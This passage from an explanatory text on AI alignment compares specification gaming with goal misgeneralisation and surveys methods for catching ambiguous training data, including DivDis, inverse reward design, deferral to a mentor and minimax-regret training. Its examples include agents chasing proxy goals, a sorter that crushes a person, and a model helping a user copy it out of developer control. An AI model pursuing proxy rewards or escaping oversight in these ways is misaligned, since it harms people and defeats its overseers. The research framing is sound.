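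Researchers distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation in slightly different ways. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, like a student who copies homework to get a good mark. DeepMind (2022) says that goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, can occur "even when" the specification is correct, which allows for it to occur under a faulty specification too. Shah and colleagues require the feedback to be correct, which keeps the two failures separate, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 also separates them. This makes the failures easier to study, but it leaves no name for a system that learns the wrong version of an already wrong reward.

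### When nobody scored the excluded case

Suppose two engineers each train a sorter on the same 1,000 lifeless objects, one with hand labels and the other with labels from the position device. The labels are identical, so the sorters are too. If both sorters then crush the surveyor, who was in neither training set, the test gives a different result for each, because the first engineer would have labelled her "leave" and the device would have labelled her "crush".

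The verdict therefore depends on whether a score function can be correct about a case it was never applied to. One view is that it can, because the function is separate from the data. Shah and colleagues write the score as s(f, D), where f is the learned rule and D is a dataset, so an engineer can keep s and replace the training data with new cases. Langosco and colleagues similarly define a reward for every valid situation and action, including those absent from training.

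The best argument for this view is that in many systems anyone can check the score. CoinRun gives 10 points for reaching the coin wherever it is, so researchers can move the coin and see how the agent's reward changes. When they trained new agents with randomly placed coins, they changed the levels but not the reward. That distinction would be hard to describe if a narrow set of levels automatically made the reward wrong. "Misgeneralisation" would then mean the same as "specification error", and engineers would lose a useful guide to which part to repair.

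The opposing view is that the training data are part of the specification. In their post, Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" in this broad sense, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. Four of them later worked on the paper by Shah and colleagues, whose full title includes the claim that correct specifications "aren't enough" for correct goals. In the broad sense, the training levels in CoinRun made the specification incorrect, so the agent isn't an example of a wrong goal learned from a correct specification.

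Langosco and colleagues sometimes use "specify" broadly as well. When their agent chose a yellow gem over a red line, they suggested that more varied mazes or a different kind of network might be necessary to "specify" the intended behaviour. CSET also describes fitting a set of example pairs as a proxy for classifying any image correctly, which makes the examples part of the design objective.

The best argument for the broader view is that the score function affects training only through its ratings of the training cases. Two score functions that agree on every training case therefore produce the same system, as they did for the two sorters, even if they would rate other cases differently.

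The distinction between changing the data and changing the score function can also be arbitrary. Training adds up a score for every example. To give untreated collapsed lungs more influence on an X-ray classifier's training, an engineer can give each of those images four times the weight or include four copies of each. The total score is the same either way, so the training problem is too. But weighting the images looks like changing the score function, while copying them looks like changing the data, so the test's question about repairs has no clear answer.

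Treating the score function as separate from the data works best when someone can state the missing score without guessing. A game's program computes it. For hand labels, an engineer can ask the same people to label the new case under the same instructions. They would presumably all label the surveyor "leave", so it makes sense to call their earlier feedback correct. But if they disagreed, as InstructGPT's raters may have done about harmful questions, there would be no single score function to call correct.

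Sometimes the missing label can't exist. When a judge jails a defendant, no one can observe whether that defendant would have appeared in court after being released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the answer from released defendants with similar records. Because cases reached strict and lenient judges almost at random, they could also compare how different judges treated similar defendants. This gave them evidence about the missing outcomes, but they still had to assume that judges weren't acting on important information missing from the records.

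In other cases, the designers never decided what they wanted. In the yellow-gem test, nobody had decided whether a red line or a yellow gem should count as the closer substitute for a yellow line. A designer who chooses the red line after seeing the result is adding to the specification, and the agent's earlier behaviour can't have violated that addition.

The narrower view is usually more useful for repairing a system, because the engineer can use it to decide whether to collect more cases or change how they are scored. The broader view is more useful before release. A team that checks only the reward for CoinRun will find nothing wrong with it. If the team also counts the training levels as part of the specification, it has to explain why the coin is always next to the wall.

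## Methods for noticing what the training data left open

In a well-known story about neural networks, a network trained to detect tanks learned to detect the weather instead. In the version Neil Fraser published in 1998, a Pentagon team took 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a network on half of each group, and it classified the photographs correctly, but its answers on a new set were random. Eventually someone noticed that the team had taken all the original tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

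The story is probably a legend. In other versions the tanks are in the sunshine, and the essay *Detecting Tanks* quotes a printed version from 1992 that already calls it a "legend". It may have started with the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who recalled hearing a talk in the 1960s about a network that could detect tanks in pictures. He suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether he was right.

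In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman deliberately built the faulty detector. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and trained an image classifier that separated the two groups perfectly. They then gave it unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. In a sample of 30, most of the pictures at the "tank" end of its ranking contained no tank.

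A person looking at the original photographs could have seen that the labels fitted several concepts, such as tanks and no tanks, sunny and cloudy, or bright and dim. They might then have asked which one the team meant. Training data that fit several concepts contain an *inductive ambiguity*, and a system that detected it could ask the same question.

Many methods let a classifier ask a human for labels, but they usually assume that the classifier's rule is basically right and only its exact boundary is uncertain. A tank detector that had learned brightness would ask about pictures of medium brightness. If these contained no tanks, the human would answer "no tank" each time, and the detector would learn that a tank picture has to be very bright. Similarly, the crate sorter would ask about objects close to its 5-metre boundary, but never about the surveyor at 9 metres. To notice the ambiguity,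 the sorter would have to compare at least two different rules.

### Learning several rules at once

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network to learn several rules and then ask a human which is right. Their method, DivDis, needs a labelled training set and unlabelled cases from the setting where the classifier will be used. In their example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones include a few cows in the desert.

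The network has a shared body and two or more "heads" that each give their own answer. Training rewards every head for matching the labels. On the unlabelled pictures, it also penalises *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding the heads for disagreeing wouldn't be enough, because one could give the opposite of the other's answer while using the same feature. An optional penalty stops a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same label.

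One head may then classify by animal and the other by background. The method chooses between them by finding the unlabelled pictures on which they disagree most, having a human label a few, and keeping the head that gets more of them right. One labelled picture, such as a cow in the desert, could be enough.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In the labelled pictures, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Two networks trained separately in the usual way reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better one raised this to 36.0%. DivDis reached 82.4%. With 4 labels from the new setting, it also did better than two other methods that had 128.

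The method was less successful on a set of celebrity faces where the misleading feature didn't match the label perfectly. It reached 55.0% accuracy on the hardest group, while the best competing method reached 81.1%. But the competing method had used group labels to choose its settings, and fell to 40.6% without them.

Making the heads' answers independent works well when the possible rules use unrelated features, such as animal and background. It suits the crate sorter less well. Suppose the sorter has a working sensor for life, its labelled objects are all crates, and its unlabelled objects include equal numbers of crates and people at near and far positions. These three rules all fit the labels:

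| Rule | Near crate | Far crate | Near person | Far person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crush anything far | leave | crush | leave | crush |
| Crush anything far and not alive | leave | crush | leave | leave |
| Crush far crates and near people | leave | crush | crush | leave |

The first and third rules are independent, since knowing one rule's output tells you nothing about the other's. The first and second are not, because the first outputs "crush" whenever the second does. No rule that fits the labels can be independent of the intended one, because the intended rule crushes only far crates and every other rule that fits the labels crushes them too. The penalty therefore favours the first and third rules, although one kills people far from the entrance and the other kills people near it.

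The method could still be useful here. The two heads would disagree about every person in the yard, so the engineers would have to label some of them. If they labelled a near person and a far person "leave", each head would get one right and one wrong. Whichever head scored higher, keeping it would leave the engineers with a dangerous machine. But if they looked at the cases they had been asked to label, they would discover the dimension they had forgotten and could add those cases to the training data.

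Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built HappyFaces, a benchmark for this problem. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces have "SAD". Some unlabelled pictures combine a smile with "SAD", or the reverse. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without being told that these are the two features. Neither classifier counts as the right one, since the designers might have wanted a program that reads text. The task is harder when the face and word conflict in fewer of the unlabelled pictures. The company found that DivDis worked best when they conflicted in about half of those pictures, which is when expression and word are independent.

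The company's own method is based on *concept extrapolation*, which means safely extending a concept learned in training to new situations. In the tank experiment, the method produced a second classifier that recognised tanks in the unlabelled pictures. Leask and colleagues say the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to tell which classifier was right.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the method to the game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. Their agent first trained in the usual way. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards, and the algorithm produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A human could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. The researchers tested four agents on new levels with randomly placed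 coins:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both possible rewards | 65.42% |
| Trains further on the reward a human chose | 71.70% |

One answer from a human helped considerably, but the last agent still missed the coin on more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is also proprietary and the company tested it itself, which weakens the evidence.

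All these methods can help with a dimension that doesn't vary in the training data, provided it varies in the unlabelled cases. Without photos of cows in the desert, for example, the heads have no cases on which to disagree. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing models without a separate unlabelled set. Disagreement can also help detect harmful changes in the mix of cases. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) tests for such changes by training classifiers to fit the original cases while disagreeing on new ones.

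The method can't detect an unmeasured dimension, because every head receives the same coordinates for a crate and a person in the same position. If the dimension is unscored, meaning that the labels ignore it, the method may even discard the right rule. For example, if a device has labelled 50 people "crush" because of their position, a head that spares people no longer fits the labels.

### Treating the reward as evidence

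A designer who writes a reward by hand usually has certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore argues that a robot should treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and trust it only in those situations.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on a map with dirt, grass and a target, and never thinks of lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows her reward literally, it may drive through it.

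Their method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that makes the robot behave well on the training map, judged by what she truly wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper, makes the same assumption. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃),

where w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote and w is a possible list of her true weights. φ̃ gives the average amount of each terrain the robot crosses on the training map when it follows w̃, and β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses this formula to work out which true weights are plausible, given the ones she wrote.

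The training map has no lava, so the entry for lava in φ̃ is 0. The formula multiplies the true weight on lava by 0, so Alice's reward gives no evidence about that weight. The crate sorter's sensor had the same problem, because it read 0 for every crate. Ordinary training left the sensor's weight at its starting value, whereas this method keeps every lava weight that seemed possible beforehand.

The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose each square of dirt takes 1 point off its score, and its planning allows for lava weights of −10, 0 and 10. It can take a short route over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a long route over eight squares of dirt.

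| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with lava | −13 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −13 |
| Long, without lava | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average score takes the short route even when it knows that it is uncertain, while one that maximises its worst-case score takes the long route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst of a sample of plausible weights.

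"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. When the robot had a separate input for each type of terrain, it avoided the lava much more reliably than one that followed Alice's reward literally. In another version, two sensors had always agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

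In a harder version, the robot had no dedicated input for lava. Each square gave it 50 numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain, and the researchers fitted the reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still mostly avoided lava, because lava produced unusual numbers and many plausible rewards gave those numbers a low score. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the planner received only that label, so lava became close to an unmeasured dimension even though it was detectable in the original numbers.

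The method is therefore best suited to unvaried dimensions, because it can correct a reward that leaves something out only if the omission made no difference in training. If the training map had contained lava and Alice had accepted a robot that drove through it, the formula would treat her reward as evidence that lava was harmless. Similarly, if a health programme's designers had accepted a ranking by cost, the formula would suggest that they wanted that ranking. For an unscored dimension, somebody has to notice that the behaviour in training was already bad.

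A robot that avoids all unfamiliar terrain will avoid lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They suggest that it ask the designer follow-up questions instead. Their method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the true reward. If the robot received only the colour of each square as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would describe what Alice wanted.

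### Deferring to a person

Another approach is to train several classifiers and ask a person whenever they disagree. This fails for the pepper-stacker because its input has no feature that separates a man from a box of the same size, so every classifier the engineers train will label both "box".

Even when the input does include the feature, the classifiers often agree. Suppose engineers train 100 crate sorters with a sensor that reads 1 for living things, and each starts with a random weight between −1 and 1 on that sensor. Training on crates never changes the weight. At 9 metres, a sorter's score for the surveyor is 8 plus its random weight, so all 100 give "crush" a probability of at least 0.999. The two separately trained bird classifiers had a similar problem. But random seeds sometimes matter more, as they did for the maze agents that chose between red and green lines, so an ordinary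 ensemble is still worth checking.

A single system can also ask for help when it is uncertain. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on a CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. They put the coin in random places and let the agent ask an expert for its next move. The expert was a second agent trained on randomly placed coins.

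First they had the agent ask whenever it was unsure which move to make, using five measures of uncertainty. Asking helped in every case, even when the agent asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the wall at the far right, after it had passed the coin. It seldom asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, because it was still confident about going right.

They then used a program that detects unusual inputs, and applied it to either the screen or the agent's activations. This worked better than measuring uncertainty about moves, but no better than asking the expert for help equally often at random times. Random requests did significantly better than the first five methods, probably because many of them came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

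To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than asking at random. The one that received the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received the agent's activations asked 6.1% of the time when a coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges, where coins were often placed.

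The researchers suggest that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed visible coins less often than invisible ones. But if the activations carry little information about the coin, a monitor that relies on them has much the same problem as the pepper-stacker. The coin was on the agent's screen, so it was only an unvaried dimension for the agent, but it would be almost unmeasured for the monitor. A monitor should therefore have access to the original input, and preferably to sensors the agent doesn't use.

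*Ambiguity Detection*, a proposal on an online forum, would make a classifier cautious by default. Ordinary classifiers divide the whole space of possible inputs among the known categories, including regions far from any training case. The proposal adds a third answer, "unknown", and penalises the classifier for the amount of space it gives to the known categories. If the crate sorter had a sensor for life, its "crush" region would shrink to fit the lifeless objects it had trained on. It would label the surveyor "unknown", even though neither the labelled nor the unlabelled data contained any people. Without the sensor, it would still label her "crush".

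The author had not tested the idea, and measuring the size of a region is impractical when the inputs are images. The penalty also can't distinguish important new features from trivial ones. If all the training crates were brown, the first blue crate would be "unknown" too. Since every training set has many features that never vary, most of them harmless, a very cautious classifier might ask about nearly everything.

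How much human checks reduce the sorter's average gain depends on what it can measure. Suppose crushing a crate gains 1, a human check subtracts 0.5, and 1 in every 1,000 far objects is a person. With a sensor for life, the sorter only needs to request checks on living things, so its average gain is 0.999 − 0.0005 = 0.9985 per object. Without one, it has to request a check on every far object, and its average gain falls to 0.499. In that case, the engineers would do better to stop the sorter if a check subtracted more than 0.999 or if nobody could check.

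Deferral can make an unmeasured dimension safe only if a person can observe what the machine can't and checks every case. The sorter's supervisor would answer "crush" 999 times out of 1,000 and might stop looking carefully. For an unvaried dimension, deferral requires far fewer checks if the machine defers at the right time. Deferral doesn't help with an unscored dimension when the system has confidently learned the wrong label, because nothing then prompts it to defer.

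### Broader training data

When a dimension doesn't vary in the training data, the simplest remedy is to add examples that vary it. Adding negated statements improved the truth probes, and moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the CoinRun failure. The new examples don't always have to cover the whole range. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it learned to collect coins wherever they were.

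The share of varied cases that training needs differs from task to task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three simple maze games and changed how often a level separated the true goal from a proxy. When the proxy was a corner where the cheese usually lay, agents kept following it until about 10% of levels separated the two, and the figure was similar for a game with keys and chests. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun would have been enough in only one of these games.

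*Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends broadening the training data separately along relevant dimensions, which should affect the system's decision, and irrelevant ones, which shouldn't. For example, if a network learns to recognise forks only from examples with three to five prongs, it may fail on a fork with two. The designers should therefore decide what counts as a fork and include examples near the limit. They should also vary the lighting and surface patterns so that the network learns to ignore them.

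For a language model, varying a relevant dimension could mean training it on decisions it might face later, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control. Varying irrelevant dimensions could mean presenting the same decision in many contexts and at many lengths. The author thinks a small proportion of such cases would add little to the cost of training, but reports no experiment on whether they would work for decisions like these. The author also warns that the training could backfire if it conflicts with the rest of what the model has learned. For example, a model trained mainly to seek power, then briefly to say it never would, might later conclude that the second lesson was mistaken.

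The label should stay the same when an irrelevant dimension changes, but may have to change when a relevant one does. If engineers thought that being alive was irrelevant to the crate sorter, they might add people to the training data and keep labelling everything by position. Whether an object is alive, which had not varied in the data before, would then vary without affecting the label, and the sorter would learn more firmly to ignore it.

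The main objection is that nobody can list all the dimensions that matter. A simulator can randomise only the features its programmers thought to include. Engineers who forgot that people might enter the yard would have left people out of the simulator too. Methods such as DivDis can help to find these dimensions, because the unlabelled cases come from the real world and the engineers only have to recognise what is unusual about them.

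Broader data doesn't help when no sensor measures a dimension or the score function leaves it out, as with the crate sorter.

### Training on the worst cases

If a simulator can produce the informative cases but they are rare, the training procedure can search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent got. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent then trains on them. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary should keep choosing levels where it is elsewhere.

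Ideally, training produces a *minimax regret* policy, which has the lowest possible regret on the worst mix of levels. The researchers prove that such a policy can't misgeneralise within the set of levels the adversary can choose from. They assume that the agent can observe everything about the level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible on every level, and the lowest possible regret is zero. If training gets within a small amount ε of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε on the adversary's worst mix, and therefore on any mix of those levels it meets later.

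In practice, the adversary has to find the right levels. One version kept a store of levels where the agent had done badly and trained the agent on them again. Another also made small random changes to those levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, all these methods worked when 1% of levels separated the goal from the proxy, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, which edited levels and had access to the best possible score on each, worked in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the two.

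That version had an unrealistic advantage, because developers usually don't know the best possible score. The other versions estimated it from the highest score the agent had achieved on a level so far. This worked badly in the game with keys and chests. Levels with few chests were the informative ones, but the agent seldom got a high score on them by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

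When there were no informative levels at the start, the methods failed unless the adversary's edits could create some. Minimax regret can therefore help with an unvaried dimension only if the simulator can vary it.

When a dimension is unmeasured, the agent can't observe everything about its situation, so some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the position-only sorter crushes a far object with probability q, and an adversary chooses whether the object is a crate or a person. The sorter's average regret is 1 − q for a crate and 10,000q for a person. Minimax regret makes the larger of these as small as possible by setting q to 1/10,001, so the sorter leaves almost every far object alone. It would do the same even if only one far object in a billion were a person, because minimax regret ignores how common each case is. This protects people who are rare in the training data but can also make the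 machine almost useless.

Regret also treats a missed opportunity and actual damage alike. An agent that does nothing and scores 0 where 100 was possible has a regret of 100, and so does an agent that causes damage and scores −90 where 10 was possible. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this criticism more generally, of measuring performance against the best possible outcome. They propose also comparing performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. If the score without an agent would have been 0 in both cases, only the second agent did harm by that standard.

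The adversary also relies on the reward being correct in the unusual levels it finds, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in exactly those cases. If the crate sorter's reward comes from the device that labels objects by position, an adversary could place the surveyor at 9 metres and the sorter would crush her. The sorter's regret would be zero, so the adversary would look for other cases.
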